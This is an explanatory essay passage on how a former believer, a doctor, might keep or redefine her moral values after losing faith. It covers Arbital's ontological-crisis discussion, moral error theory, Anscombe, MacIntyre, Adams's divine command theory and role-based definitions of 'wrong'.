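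Some creatures have no earlier attitude to return to. Arbital describes aliens who grow up taking orders from a Hive Queen and feel, before any theorising, that she knows everything and that her commands are right. Obedience to her is their earliest attitude. If one of them begins to suspect that she doesn't know everything, it could accept commands from queens who know a lot, or try to build a queen who knows as much as possible. Arbital adds that the alien would more likely just ask the queen what to do.

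| | Did the view rest on a factual mistake? | Is there an earlier attitude to return to? | Most natural response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Yes, that God exists | Yes, she minded suffering | Go back to that attitude |
| Alice | Not as far as she can tell | Yes, a feeling about just rewards | Restate the theory for atoms |
| Alien | Yes, that the queen knows everything | No | Accept a queen who knows a lot |

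The doctor may also be a little like the alien. Small children look up to their parents as if they knew everything, and part of her faith may have grown from a wish for someone like that. She can't go back to a time before she had the wish, so she could only decide how to live with it, perhaps by finding people whose advice deserves her trust.

Returning to the original concern can also mean losing good conclusions. Nobody is born believing that all thinking beings should have rights. Arbital points out that people may have come to believe this partly because they thought God created all souls equal, and that Christian theology helped bring about opposition to slavery. A society that rejected every conclusion it had reached through a false belief might stop believing in those rights. But Arbital also suspects that most explicit moral theories are incoherent, evil or both, so a rule of keeping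 them wherever possible would preserve many bad ones.

Arbital leaves three policies open: keep explicit theories unless that would be an enormous stretch, distrust those that came from fragile reasoning, or use only the pretheoretic attitudes. It considers letting one person look at where each policy would lead and reject any result that horrified them. But an ancient Greek might have been horrified to learn how little his descendants would think of a glorious death in battle. An agent also doesn't have to use the same policy for everything. The doctor can drop divine command theory and still ask, about each conviction she reached through it, whether she has since found other grounds for it. If she has ever listened to a former slave, for example, she has other grounds for opposing slavery.

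### Why consistency can't settle it

Imagine three former believers, each fully settled into a different one of the three responses. Somebody offers each a pill that would turn her into one of the others. The one who despairs thinks that nothing in a godless world is better than anything else, so she sees no reason to take it. The one who now obeys a church refuses because the church forbids it. The one who returned to her concern for the sick refuses because she would treat fewer patients afterwards. None of them has contradicted herself, so a person who wanted only to be consistent could become any of the three.

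Arbital appeals here, as it does with warmth, to the intuitions of someone who is still undecided. Valuing nothing will probably not seem very sensible to her. A person who had completely settled into despair would have no such intuitions, but Arbital suggests that humans may be lucky that they can't rewrite their own emotions. Someone who has adopted despair as an ideal still feels sorry for a crying child, and may come out of the despair.

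Arbital acknowledges that this argument is circular, because telling the doctor that she *should* keep caring about right and wrong uses one of the ideas she is wondering whether to keep. Arbital answers that once she has a clearer idea of "should", she will still approve of having kept it. This is weak support by itself, since each of the three settled believers also approves of where she ended up. The argument depends mainly on how the options look to the doctor now, while she is undecided.

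Wei Dai, who came up with the example of the coin-collecting robot, raised the possibility that no response is acceptable. Many people dislike arbitrary choices in morality, so they would want a principled way to carry their values over into a new ontology. But evolution put our everyday picture of the world together piecemeal, and there may be no principled way to translate it. He suggested that feelings of nihilism would be legitimate in that case.

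One reader replied that the problem has too many solutions. If the robot only has to keep picking up coins in ordinary houses, many translations of its goal will work. There is no solution only if one insists that the right translation be the only possible one. This reply doesn't remove the arbitrariness that troubled Wei Dai, because choosing among many equally good translations still seems arbitrary. For the doctor, though, most of the arbitrariness arises in unusual cases. Under any plausible translation of "heal the sick", she should treat a child with malaria, even if the translations differ on what she should do about a frozen brain.

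Another reader described a crisis like this. After losing the belief that the universe had a meaning, this person was depressed for about two weeks, then concluded that people care about things simply because they are built to, and found that this was enough. This report is encouraging, but other people don't recover so quickly, and knowing where a concern came from doesn't by itself show that it is worth having.

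### When the ancestors are gone

*The Pointers Problem*, an essay on how an AI system could identify what people value, asks what such a system should do if a person wants ghosts to be happy but ghosts don't exist. One reader saw no crisis in this, because a person can wish that ghosts would be happy if they existed, without believing that they do. Such a wish need never affect what the person does.

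The AI researcher Abram Demski answered with a harder case. Suppose a belief system justified almost everything by saying that it made the ancestors happy, and depended on the ancestors still being around to feel it. He listed four responses that a real person might be tempted to make. A man might, for instance, have five practices that he explained in this way, and also have looked after his mother out of love:

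| Practice | Drop whatever rested on the ancestors | Keep everything, without the ancestors | Keep everything, for the ancestors as an idea | Keep most of it, and correct the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks after his old mother | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Deals honestly in the market | Drops | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Tends the family graves | Drops | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Burns food as an offering | Drops | Keeps | Keeps | Perhaps drops |
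| Forbids his daughter to marry an outsider | Drops | Keeps | Keeps | Drops |

Doyle's program would drop whatever rested on the ancestors. That seems too drastic for honest dealing, since the man could easily find another reason to deal honestly if he looked. But keeping everything would also keep the ban on his daughter's marriage, which seems too lax because the ban does her real harm.

The two middle responses give the same results in the table, but they could lead to different choices in a new case. Suppose the village wants to build a road to the hospital through the burial ground. If the man now values the graves in their own right, he will probably object. If he is honouring an idea of his ancestors, he will ask what they would have wanted, which might be the road.

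In the last response Demski describes, the man changes his values only where ancestor worship had warped them, and keeps them where it had just been a pleasant justification for what he already thought valuable. This is close to Arbital's advice to go back to the original concern, but it keeps more of what developed later. It also takes the most judgement, because the man has to work out which practices he would have approved of anyway. In the same discussion, Demski argued that nobody should impose an answer from outside, because how to deal with such a loss depends partly on what the person suffering it would endorse.

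### If every moral claim were false

Some philosophers think everyone is in the doctor's position. According to *moral error theory*, which J. L. Mackie defended in 1977, people who call an act wrong are trying to state an objective fact, but there are no such facts. Royal Society Te Apārangi's *Moral Fictionalism and Religious Fictionalism* (2024), which summarises a collection edited by Richard Joyce and Stuart Brock, compares error theorists with atheists. Both have decided that a whole way of talking is mistaken and must now decide what to do with it.

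In *The 'Now What' Problem for Error Theory*, the philosopher Matt Lutz treats what error theorists should do with their moral beliefs as a question about means, since they can't appeal to what is morally right. He asks which policy best serves things that nearly everyone wants, such as true beliefs and good relations with friends. The answer isn't obvious. In *Sorting Out Solutions to the Now-What Problem*, Jaquet (2020) points out that atheists generally stop believing that God disapproves of things, but if all beliefs about arithmetic turned out to be false, people should still believe that 1 + 1 = 2, because stopping would be disastrous.

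Consider again the dying man who asks the doctor whether he will recover. While she had her faith, she thought that lying to him would be wrong. Philosophers have given error theorists four main kinds of advice about such a belief:

| Advice | What happens to "lying to him would be wrong" | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Abolitionism | She stops thinking it and saying it | She loses a check on what she does |
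| Fictionalism | She plays along with it, as with a story | A story may not stop her when a lie is convenient |
| Conservationism | She believes it at the bedside and rejects it when doing philosophy | She contradicts herself |
| Substitutionism | She replaces it with something similar, such as "I disapprove of lying to him" | Other people may misunderstand her |

Abolitionists would give up the idea of wrongness, as chemists gave up the idea of phlogiston, a substance they had once believed was involved in burning. Lutz doubts that people could do this, because they learn moral habits so early in life. He also thinks that anyone who managed it would make more mistakes about their own long-term interests. At three in the morning, a comforting lie may seem the easiest way for the doctor to end the conversation. If she had a settled belief that lying is wrong, she wouldn't have to work out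 the consequences while exhausted.

Joyce wants to keep this benefit without the false belief. In *Moral Fictionalism*, he recommends that people *make-believe* that lying is wrong, by which he means that they accept the claim in everyday life but are disposed to reject it when thinking most critically. He also describes much of the history of moral philosophy as thinkers trying desperately to prove their own preferences correct.

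Lutz replies that someone who runs onto a stage to save the princess has forgotten that it is a play. If make-believe stops the doctor from telling a lie she would otherwise have told, then she is also acting on a story as if it were true. If it doesn't, she gains nothing from it. This argument seems too strict, since a runner can speed up by imagining a dog chasing her without believing in the dog. But the doctor needs a rule that will last for years, and the effect of imagining a dog probably wouldn't last that long.

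Jonas Olson, who defends conservationism, would have the doctor keep the belief and put error theory out of her mind except in places like the seminar room. He compares this to believing a politician during a brilliant speech despite knowing that she is a liar. Lutz answers that the listener has changed her mind and will change it back when the speech is over. The doctor also might not be able to keep the two settings separate for long, because the dying man could ask her *why* it would be wrong to lie to him, and she would have to think about philosophy at the bedside.

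Lutz recommends substitution. He divides what people believe about a thing into negotiable and non-negotiable parts. For example, an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good creator who had never given Moses the Ten Commandments would still be God, but a creator who wasn't good would not be. Error theorists think that nothing has all the non-negotiable features of wrongness. Lutz suggests that they find a concept with most of those features and use the old words for it. In his main example, the substitute is the speaker's own disapproval. This method starts like the search for the nearest thing to God, but has the same result as returning to one's pretheoretic attitudes.

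Jaquet argues that this is a version of abolitionism. If making a moral judgement means claiming to state an objective fact, then "I disapprove of lying to him" is not a moral judgement, and an abolitionist can accept it too. The abolitionist might invent a word to express that disapproval, such as "rong". Jaquet adds that people are moved to act by their attitudes, not by the sentences that express them, so two doctors who both hate to deceive a patient will behave alike whatever word they use for it.

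That makes the choice among the four policies less important for the doctor than it looks, as long as she hates deceiving the man. The choice matters most on nights when she is too tired to feel anything. This may be one reason why most self-described error theorists want to preserve morality's role in people's lives, according to *Morality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a 2024 book by Joyce.

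### A law without a lawgiver

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought that people who stop believing in God should also give up the idea of moral obligation. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), she argued that expressions like "morally ought" got their special force from an older view of ethics as divine law. Most of her contemporaries had abandoned that view but still used the expressions. She compared this to keeping the notion of a criminal after a society had abolished and forgotten criminal law and courts.

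Anscombe, who was a Catholic, also considered some replacements for the divine lawgiver. She was unimpressed by the norms of society, because they can be bad. She thought Kant's idea of making laws for oneself was absurd, since a lawgiver needs power over those subject to the law. She advised people who don't believe in a divine lawgiver to ask whether an act is unjust or untruthful instead of whether it is "morally wrong".

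This is a serious objection for anyone who hopes to keep obligation unchanged, but it threatens the doctor's goals much less. She can still see that lying to the dying man would be untruthful and would betray his trust, and she can still care about that. But she can no longer say that a law gives him a claim on her whether or not she cares. She would miss that argument most with a colleague who doesn't care about patients at all.

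In *Ethics without errors*, Lenman (2014) rejects the premise that moral practice needs a theological or other non-natural foundation to make sense. He holds that people use moral language mainly to express shared commitments and coordinate their actions. Without moral words, they would still have to settle questions about human welfare and social order, so critics of morality often bring back its standards under other names. If he is right, an obligation rests on the people who share it, and the doctor's colleague has to answer to them.

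A different kind of reply, from Arbital, is that a hunter-gatherer who has never debated the nature of ethics has no settled view on whether rightness must be a basic property of the universe. The demand for such a property may therefore be part of a theory, not part of the feeling that some acts are wrong. Anscombe could answer that centuries of Christianity have shaped what obligation feels like to modern Europeans. The children who thought stealing would be wrong without a divine rule are some evidence against her, since many of them came from communities where the idea of divine law was still influential. But they may have meant only that stealing hurts people, which she never denied.

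In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre used Polynesian taboos as an example of rules that people still followed after the reasons for them had been lost. Sailors on Captain Cook's third voyage learned that men and women were not allowed to eat together, but the islanders couldn't explain why. About forty years later, in 1819, King Kamehameha II abolished the taboos in Hawaii, and MacIntyre was struck by how easily they were given up. He concluded that the taboos had once belonged with beliefs that made sense of them, and that without those beliefs they had become prohibitions nobody could defend. He asked why modern talk of moral obligation should be any different.

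The comparison should worry the former believer who never cancelled her donations and the man who keeps all his customs but no longer has his ancestors as a reason for them. Both may continue these practices for years, until someone with enough influence suggests stopping.

But forgetting the reasons for the Hawaiian taboos was only part of why they fell. Foreign sailors had been breaking them for decades without any visible punishment from the gods. Two of the late king's widows, who were powerful and had much to gain, pressed his son to end the taboos. The new king's cousin still cared enough about the old religion to take up arms for it, and he died in battle that December. Hawaiians who now ate together also still had reasons unrelated to taboo not to rob or kill one another. MacIntyre's example is therefore a better guide to whether the doctor will keep observing the Sabbath than to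 whether she will stay honest.

### Same value, or a different agent?

Ngo has worried that many human values will not fit into a much better understanding of the world. For example, someone who disapproves of betting may find it hard to keep disapproving after realising that every choice under uncertainty is a kind of bet.

In the discussion that followed, one participant argued that real values always survive a change of worldview. A boy who comes home expecting a cake his mother promised, and finds that she was too busy to bake it, still likes cake as much as before and may bake one himself. In the same way, the participant argued, a believer who learns that there is no God has discovered only that the world contains less of what she values.

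A critic objected that the cake doesn't make anything else good, whereas believers think God does. God is part of how they understand everything, so they can't subtract God and add up what remains. The critic concluded that when a believer loses her faith, one agent dies and another takes over the same body, as a new government might take over a country. A truly committed believer will say she can't imagine being an unbeliever, and she would not accept her future unbelieving self as a legitimate successor.

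The defender replied that religions encourage believers to feel this way, so the feeling is poor evidence, especially if the unbeliever later disagrees. That is fair, but the unbeliever isn't neutral either, since they may want to see what they value now as a legitimate continuation of what they valued before.

The view that real values always survive also risks becoming true by definition. Its defender suggested that values might *be* whatever survives a change of ontology. The critic then asked what you would do if you discovered that everything you had done had secretly served a deep goal of ending the world, and that you could prevent the world's end only by jumping out of a window. A person who jumped would seem to have rejected her own deepest goal. The defender answered that jumping would be a mistake by the agent's own standards, caused by bad habits of thought. Given that answer,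 it is hard to see what behaviour could count against the view.

Another participant thought that God's nonexistence need not change anything. Mathematicians reason about infinite numbers that don't exist in the physical world, and a believer could likewise keep consulting God in her imagination. This is like honouring the ancestors as an idea. Doing so might preserve the doctor's habit of asking what a merciful God would want, but an imagined God can't take her to heaven.

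The earlier question about the Sabbath, whether the doctor would rest if God turned out to exist and to have commanded it, suggests a more general test. Say that a person has kept a value if, given the same supposed facts, she would make the same choices as before. Here are three questions about a child with a fever, with answers that the doctor might have given before and after losing her faith:

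| Supposed facts | Her choice as a believer | Her choice now |
|---|---|---|
| God exists and commands her to treat the child | Treat the child | Treat the child |
| There is no God | Treat the child | Treat the child |
| God exists and commands her to let the child die | Let the child die | Treat the child |

Her first two answers suggest that she values the child's recovery as she did before. The third shows that she now cares less about obedience. If she had still said she would obey, she would be like the boy who lost his cake but still liked cake.

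The test can also detect a value that had almost never affected what someone did. Suppose a believer gives each option two scores, g for how much it pleases God and h for how much it helps the sick. She chooses the option with the highest g and uses h only to break ties. Since two options rarely please God exactly equally, h almost never affects her choice. When she loses her faith, g becomes the same for every option, so her choices depend entirely on h. She may behave so differently that her friends think she has new values, but she ranks states of the world by the same rule as before.

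It fails for the believer the critic had in mind. If she could not suppose that there was no God, she had no answer to the second question before she lost her faith, so there is nothing to compare her present answer with. Lutz's distinction may help, because she could ask which parts of her old value she would have refused to trade away. If she would have said that mercy without God is not mercy at all, she now has a different but closely related value. If she would have been willing to give up God's part in it, she still has the old value.

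Even then, it would be strange to treat her as a different person for every purpose. Suppose she once swore before God to a dying woman that she would pay for the schooling of the woman's daughter. On the critic's view, the agent who made that promise no longer exists, but hardly anyone would accept this as an excuse for not paying the fees. Her vow to the mission to convert her patients is different, because she could keep it only by teaching them something she believes is false, and the mission would probably not want her to do that.

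## Defining a value by the job it does

The doctor thinks it would be wrong to break her promise about the girl's school fees. She thought so when she made it, too, but back then she would have said that an act is wrong when God forbids it. If that was what she *meant* by "wrong", she still uses the word but no longer has the belief she had then. If it was only her theory about wrong acts, she can give up the theory and keep the belief.

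A *role-based definition* would let her keep the belief. It defines a value as whatever property best does a certain job, and leaves open which property that is.

### Water before chemistry

In 1750 nobody knew that water was H₂O, but English speakers knew what they meant by "water". In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam used cases like this to argue that people can fix what a word refers to before they know the nature of the thing. *Divine Command Metaethics Modified Again* (Adams, 1979) develops one of Putnam's examples. Suppose visitors from space had landed in England in 1750 with a clear, tasteless liquid that dissolved sugar and salt. It would have passed every test the English had for water, but they could sensibly have wondered whether it was water. If it was a different compound, XYZ, then it was not water, even though nobody could have shown this at the time.

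On Putnam's account, speakers knew, roughly, that water is any liquid of the same nature as most of the stuff they had been calling "water". Chemists later discovered what that nature was, but this didn't change the meaning of the word. Similarly, people who believed that heat was a fluid could argue about heat with people who believed it was motion, because both meant whatever makes a fire hot.

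Chemists had to discover that water is H₂O, but since it is, no other substance could be water. If the rivers of another world were full of a different substance, XYZ, they would contain no water, whatever the inhabitants called it. Adams makes the same point about people. Only historical evidence could show that Levi the tax collector was Matthew the apostle, but if they were the same man, there is no possible world in which they are different people.

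### Adams and Stout

Adams, a Christian, had published a different view in 1973. He proposed that for some Jewish and Christian believers, "wrong" partly means "contrary to God's commands". They also use the word to express opposition to an act. The two uses fit together only while believers trust God to be loving. If God commanded Adams to make hurting people his chief aim in life, he would not call disobedience wrong, because he could not bring himself to oppose it. He predicted that his concept of wrongness would then "break down", and that he would no longer be prepared to call anything wrong.

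Jeffrey Stout, a scholar of religious ethics, assessed this view in *Metaethics and the Death of Meaning* (1978). He doubted that the breakdown would be so drastic, because a believer's use of "wrong" also depends on many firm convictions that don't mention God. Stout pointed out that without those convictions, it would be hard to see why a command to be cruel should trouble Adams. Adams agreed and withdrew the prediction.

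Adams did not accept Stout's wider theory that a word's meaning depends on its place in a person's whole network of beliefs, with the firmest beliefs counting most. He thought that how firmly people hold a principle has little to do with whether it is a necessary truth. A doubting believer may be much surer that cruelty is wrong than that God exists, and still accept that wrongness consists in going against God's commands. The doctor was probably in that position during her last year of faith.

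In 1979 Adams removed God from the meaning of "wrong". On his account, anyone who can use the word properly knows that wrongness is a property of acts, and that people generally oppose acts they think are wrong and count wrongness as a reason for opposing them. Such a person also has some opinions about which acts are wrong. Wrongness itself is whatever property best fills this role.

Adams gave five conditions for a property to fill the role of wrongness, without claiming that the list was complete. Whether an act has the property should not depend on what anyone thinks. The property should belong to at least a central group of the acts people think wrong, such as torturing children for fun, and it should help to explain how people came to think them wrong. Understanding the property should give people more reason to oppose these acts. It should also fit other common intuitions as far as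 possible, including the intuition that right and wrong depend on a standard more sacred than any human will or institution.

To illustrate the condition about reasons, he imagined that all wrong acts, and no others, produced a certain pleasant sensation. It would be absurd to conclude that wrongness *is* the production of that sensation, because the sensation is no reason to oppose anything.

Adams thought the best candidate for wrongness was being contrary to the commands of a loving God. He included "loving" so that a command to be cruel would create no obligation. A utilitarian might instead propose failing to maximise human happiness, and a Marxist might propose acting against the interests of the progressive class. On Adams's account, these are rival theories about the same property.

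*Religious Ethics in a Pluralistic Society* (Adams, 1993) holds that "wrong" means the same thing to believers and atheists. Children learn that it is wrong to take other people's things long before they hear of any ethical theory. People can disagree about what wrongness is and still know this, just as they can disagree about what numbers are without doubting that two plus two is four.

### If there is no loving God

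Adams nevertheless continued to hold that if there were no loving God, nothing would be wrong. This sounds like the theory the doctor held as a student, on which the death of God leaves healing no better than poisoning. The resemblance is misleading, because there are two questions one might be asking, and Adams also described a slightly different theory that answers one of them differently:

| | Adams's theory | The variant |
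|---|---|---|
| A loving God exists. Would cruelty be wrong in an imaginary world without one? | No | Yes, if some other property filled the role there |
| It turns out that no loving God exists. Is cruelty wrong? | Yes, if some other property fills the role | Yes, if some other property fills the role |

On Adams's theory, if a loving God exists, wrongness is the property of being contrary to God's commands. No act in a godless world would have that property, just as no river of XYZ would contain water. People in that world could still use the word "wrong" much as people do here, and they wouldn't always be mistaken, because their word would refer to whatever filled the role there.

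The doctor is asking about the actual world. If that world contains no loving God, Adams was mistaken about what wrongness is, and by his own account wrongness is whatever the best remaining theory identifies it with. Likewise, if chemists had found that the rivers had always been full of XYZ, they would have concluded that water was XYZ, not that there was no water. The doctor can therefore accept nearly all of Adams's paper and still think that poisoning her patients would be wrong.

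Adams in effect ranks one candidate first and leaves room for others if it fails. Some documents written for AI systems do the same with ordered fallbacks. Adams's account doesn't guarantee that any of the other candidates will be good enough.

The candidate closest to her old view is what a loving God *would* command if there were one. Adams (1987), in *Divine Commands and the Social Nature of Obligation*, rejects it. He doubts that every loving God would issue the same commands, and he thinks a loving God could have given different principles about euthanasia from those Adams believed to be in force. So the doctor would get no answer if a patient asked her to help him die. Adams also thinks people care much less about what somebody would have demanded of them than about what somebody does demand.

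She might look next at the demands that real people make. Adams thinks these fill a good part of the role, and uses guilt to show it. Suppose a man has wronged a friend and they no longer speak. His guilt will go if the friend forgives him, but will only ease if he learns that the quarrel did his friend good. His guilt therefore seems to consist largely in a damaged relationship with someone who had a demand on him. But people can demand terrible things. Adolf Eichmann's superiors required him to arrange the transport of Jews to extermination camps, and in a purely sociological sense this was his duty. A definition in terms of human demands needs a way to tell good demands from bad ones.

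Adams (2002), in *Responses*, sketches how an unbeliever might explain moral obligation without God's commands. People are obliged to meet their society's demands if those demands are good, and if they are bad, to follow the rules that it would be best for a society to accept. Adams doubts that there is a single best set of rules, since several sets may have different advantages. An act that some of them forbid and others permit will then have no definite moral status. He still prefers to base obligation on God's commands, but he grants that it may be reasonable for people who don't believe in God to accept this loss of definiteness.

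Sullivan (1994) argues in *Why Adams Needs to Modify His Divine-Command Theory One More Time* that, even if God exists, the condition about explaining people's judgements may pick out something other than God's commands. If God forbids things out of love, then love comes before the commands in the chain of causes, and wrongness should be whatever goes against love. If God also acts from justice and other motives, there may be several kinds of wrongness, just as there are two minerals that people call jade. Sullivan suggests that Adams could avoid this problem by supposing that God has so many motives that the commands are the first link in the chain worth picking out.

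The doctor thinks there is no such chain. If she asks what led people to call lying wrong, she will probably find that they had been deceived and hadn't liked it. This supports a definition that mentions harm to people.

### Replacing the name with a variable

The philosopher David Lewis worked out a general version of this method. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), he imagines a detective who explains a crime by describing what three people did, calling them X, Y and Z. The listeners understand the story before they know who the three are. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, they *realise* the detective's theory. If it is true of no other trio, they are its unique realisation. Lewis had described the same procedure for scientific terms in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), where variables replace the new terms that a theory introduces.

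Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit apply this to morality. Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, start with what people commonly accept about right and wrong, which they divide into three kinds of statement. Some link ordinary facts to moral verdicts ("Killing is typically wrong"). Others link moral verdicts to one another ("The best option is always permissible"). The rest link moral beliefs to behaviour ("People who think they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians"). One then joins all the statements into a single long sentence, replaces each moral word with a variable, and looks for properties that make the sentence true:

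y is wrong if and only if ∃x₁ … ∃xₙ [T(x₁, …, xₙ) and y has xᵢ]

Here T is the long sentence, x₁ to xₙ are the variables that replaced the moral words, and xᵢ is the one that replaced "wrongness". In words, an act is wrong if it has the property that plays the role of wrongness in what people accept about morality. No moral word remains on the right-hand side. In *Precis of Finite and Infinite Goods*, Adams (2002) has a more modest aim. He describes the role partly in evaluative terms and does not try to eliminate them.

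The full list of accepted statements would be enormous, but five are enough to show how the method works. The table lists them with W in place of "wrong". One candidate for W is "contrary to the commands of a loving God". The other, adapted from Adams's suggestion for unbelievers, is "forbidden by the rules that it would be best for a society to accept". The full method would also replace words such as "fairly" with variables, but here W is the only one.

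| Accepted truth | God's commands, if God exists | God's commands, if there is no God | Best rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Torturing a child for fun is W | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2. Telling patients the truth is not normally W | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. If an act is W, its victim may fairly resent it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. People who think an act is W tend to avoid it | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| 5. W depends on a standard more sacred than any human will | Yes | No | No |
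| Score, counting "partly" as ½ | 5 | 3 | 3½ |

The "best rules" candidate gets only half a mark for the fourth statement because people may not care much about breaking an ideal rule that nobody around them enforces.

The middle column shows that counting the true statements isn't enough. If there is no God, no act goes against God's commands. The second and third statements are then trivially true, and the fourth is true because believers still avoid what they think God forbids. So a property that no act has ever had scores within half a mark of the "best rules" candidate, even though identifying wrongness with that property would mean that torturing a child isn't wrong.

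So some of the statements must count for more than others. Suppose the first has a weight of 4 and the others 1 each, for a maximum score of 8. God's commands still score 8 if God exists, but only 3 if there is no God. The "best rules" candidate scores 6½, or 81 per cent.

### How near is near enough?

If the doctor requires 75 per cent, the "best rules" candidate passes, and some acts are wrong. If she requires 90 per cent, no candidate in the table passes without God, and she should agree with error theorists like Mackie that nothing is wrong. An error theorist could also reject any candidate that doesn't satisfy the fifth statement, however well it does on the others. Two people who set different thresholds could agree about every act and fact in the table and still disagree about whether anything is wrong.

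The history of science provides no general rule for when to keep a term after the theory behind it changes. "Atom" comes from a Greek word for something that can't be cut, but physicists kept the term after they learned to split atoms. They gave up caloric, although some beliefs about it, such as that it flows from hot bodies to cold ones, are roughly true of heat.

It is also unclear which statements belong on the list. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, calls this the main puzzle about definitions of this kind, since nothing seems to decide which of a theory's assumptions help to define its terms. The choice matters because, as the example showed, a single statement can change which property the list leads to.

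Shortening the list or lowering the threshold causes the opposite problem. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objects that a common morality weak enough to guarantee that something satisfies it may also be weak enough for more than one set of properties to satisfy it. Suppose the doctor keeps only the first two statements. The "best rules" candidate passes, but so does "causes avoidable suffering", if telling patients the truth normally spares them more suffering than it causes. The two candidates can still disagree when the dying man asks whether he will recover, because the best rules may forbid a comforting lie that would avoid suffering.

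Adams admitted that there was no fully objective procedure for choosing which property to identify with wrongness. Making that choice partly means giving the property a place in one's own life, so he thought it reasonable for what attracts and repels a person to influence it. Acts might still have the chosen property regardless of how that person feels about them. The doctor could therefore rule out the lie because she hates deceiving people, and still hold that deceiving them would be wrong even if she stopped minding.

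### Moral Twin Earth

Another objection begins with the comparison to water. In the early 1990s the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a planet called Moral Twin Earth. Its people call acts "right" and "wrong", usually avoid the acts they call wrong, and take these judgements as seriously as people on Earth do. But they feel guilt more readily than people on Earth, and sympathy less readily. Suppose that, as a result, their use of "wrong" tracks whether an act breaks certain rules, whatever the consequences, while its use on Earth tracks whether an act has worse consequences than some alternative.

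An explorer from Earth tells a dying man on the other planet a kind lie and insists that it wasn't wrong, but the man's daughter insists that it was. If "wrong" refers on each planet to the property that fits its use there, both are correct and they have nothing to argue about. Likewise, if they called different liquids "water", they would soon realise that they were using the word for different things. But Horgan and Timmons expect most people to think that the explorer and the daughter really do disagree about whether the lie was wrong. If so, moral words don't get their reference the way "water" does.

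Jackson and Pettit's optimistic reply to worries of this kind is that people revise their moral views as they find inconsistencies and discard attitudes they can't defend. The definition should use the list of moral views people would end up with, which Jackson and Pettit call *mature folk morality*, and different communities may converge on the same list. If communities don't converge, Jackson and Pettit accept that some apparent moral disagreements are only verbal. They add that this could happen on any theory of moral language, since it is always an open question whether two people, or speakers of English and Croatian, mean the same thing by their moral words.

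The list could also include only the statements that people on both planets accept. The explorer and the daughter would then be arguing about which property best fills a role they share. This preserves their disagreement, but it shortens the list, and a short list brings back Williamson's problem.

Horgan and Timmons seem to be right that no role will fix a single property for every possible community, but their objection does less to weaken the doctor's reasons for wanting a role-based definition. She wants to know whether she still believes what she believed twenty years ago, and her list has changed much less than her picture of the universe. She also shares most of the list with the believers at her hospital. Adams describes a philosophy department whose members hold different ethical theories but can still agree on how to treat a student, because they all accept that the department should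 apply its rules consistently.

### A list from the old worldview

A believer would be especially likely to accept the fifth statement in the table, about a sacred standard. The doctor may have learned it in church, and if so, it would be odd for it to determine whether anything is wrong now that she has left. This matters a great deal if she uses the stricter threshold, because removing the statement lowers the maximum from 8 to 7 and raises the "best rules" candidate from 81 to 93 per cent, which is enough to pass.

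In *Prospects for a Metaethical Argument for Theism*, Adams considers the charge that he finds it intuitive that the good and the right are "above us" only because he is a theist. He replies that many naturalists may equally reject this intuition so easily because of their naturalism, and that generations of readers have found the idea attractive in Plato, who was not a theist of Adams's kind. This is a fair reply, and it gives the doctor a reason not to delete the statement just because believers like it. But it also makes her attachment to the statement weak evidence that it belongs on the list.

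Unbelievers may want to keep some of what the fifth statement was meant to protect. Most of them think a whole society can be wrong about slavery, so they need a standard that doesn't depend on what any society accepts. The standard doesn't have to be sacred or have the lawgiver whose absence troubled Anscombe. The doctor could therefore replace the fifth statement with "An act can be W even if every society permits it", which the "best rules" candidate satisfies.

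Sullivan (2006), in *Review of Finite and Infinite Goods*, makes a related complaint about Adams's later list of requirements for moral obligation, which includes the requirement that obligations be largely objective. Sullivan agrees that they are, but he doesn't think writing objectivity into the definition is enough to refute people who deny it. The same applies to unbelievers. If the doctor deletes every statement that her favourite candidate fails, the candidate is bound to pass. She needs a reason for each deletion that she would accept even if it hurt the candidate, such as that the statement makes no sense without God.

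### Changing the subject

Adams himself thought there was a limit to how far people could revise their opinions about which acts are wrong "without changing the subject entirely". Rudolf Carnap recommended replacing vague everyday concepts with more exact ones, as zoologists had replaced an everyday concept of fish that included whales. The philosopher P. F. Strawson similarly objected in 1963 that if an everyday concept puzzles someone, a different concept won't solve the puzzle. A devout colleague might raise the same objection if he asked the doctor whether it is *wrong* to lie to the dying man and she told him which rules it would be best for a society to accept.

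Sally Haslanger, Amie Thomasson and Herman Cappelen all favour revising concepts, but they differ on the role of a concept's function. Haslanger starts by asking what people need a concept for, and will accept a definition that departs from ordinary usage if it serves those purposes better. Thomasson also gives weight to function. Cappelen thinks people can go on discussing the same topic while the meanings of their words change, but he doubts that concepts generally have functions definite enough to determine whether the topic is still the same.

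His doubt seems more serious for a word like "salmon" than for "wrong". Jackson and Pettit argue that people came to need moral words because they lived together and had to settle conflicts between their interests. If the doctor and her colleague can use "wrong" to settle whether to tell the man the truth, her revised concept still does this job, and she can reasonably keep the word.

It doesn't do every job the old one did. Suppose she once lied to a patient who has since died. When she believed in God, she thought she had offended God as well as the patient, and that God could forgive her. She can still think the lie was wrong, but nobody is left who can forgive her.

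## Testing whether the new justification is a good one

The doctor had a lot of freedom in redefining "wrong", and with that much freedom a person can justify almost anything she already wants to do. Anyone who finds a new justification for an old goal risks *rationalisation*, which means inventing a reason to keep what one already wanted.

A person who finds a new justification for an old goal always has the goal before the reason, so that order can't show whether the reason is good. The doctor also can't trust her new reasons just because they convince her. According to *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of psychology research, people's moral judgements can bias the reasoning that follows them, for example about whether a legal procedure was fair.

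### "It's just wrong"

In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) studied what happens when people run out of reasons. They gave students at the University of Virginia three stories to judge. In one, a man, Heinz, considers stealing a drug that could save his dying wife. In another, an adult brother and sister, Julie and Mark, have sex once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and decide not to do it again. In the third, a woman who works in a pathology laboratory cooks and eats a piece of a donated corpse. The researchers also offered the students juice in which the experimenter had dipped a sterilised cockroach, and two dollars to sign a paper, with no legal force, selling their soul.

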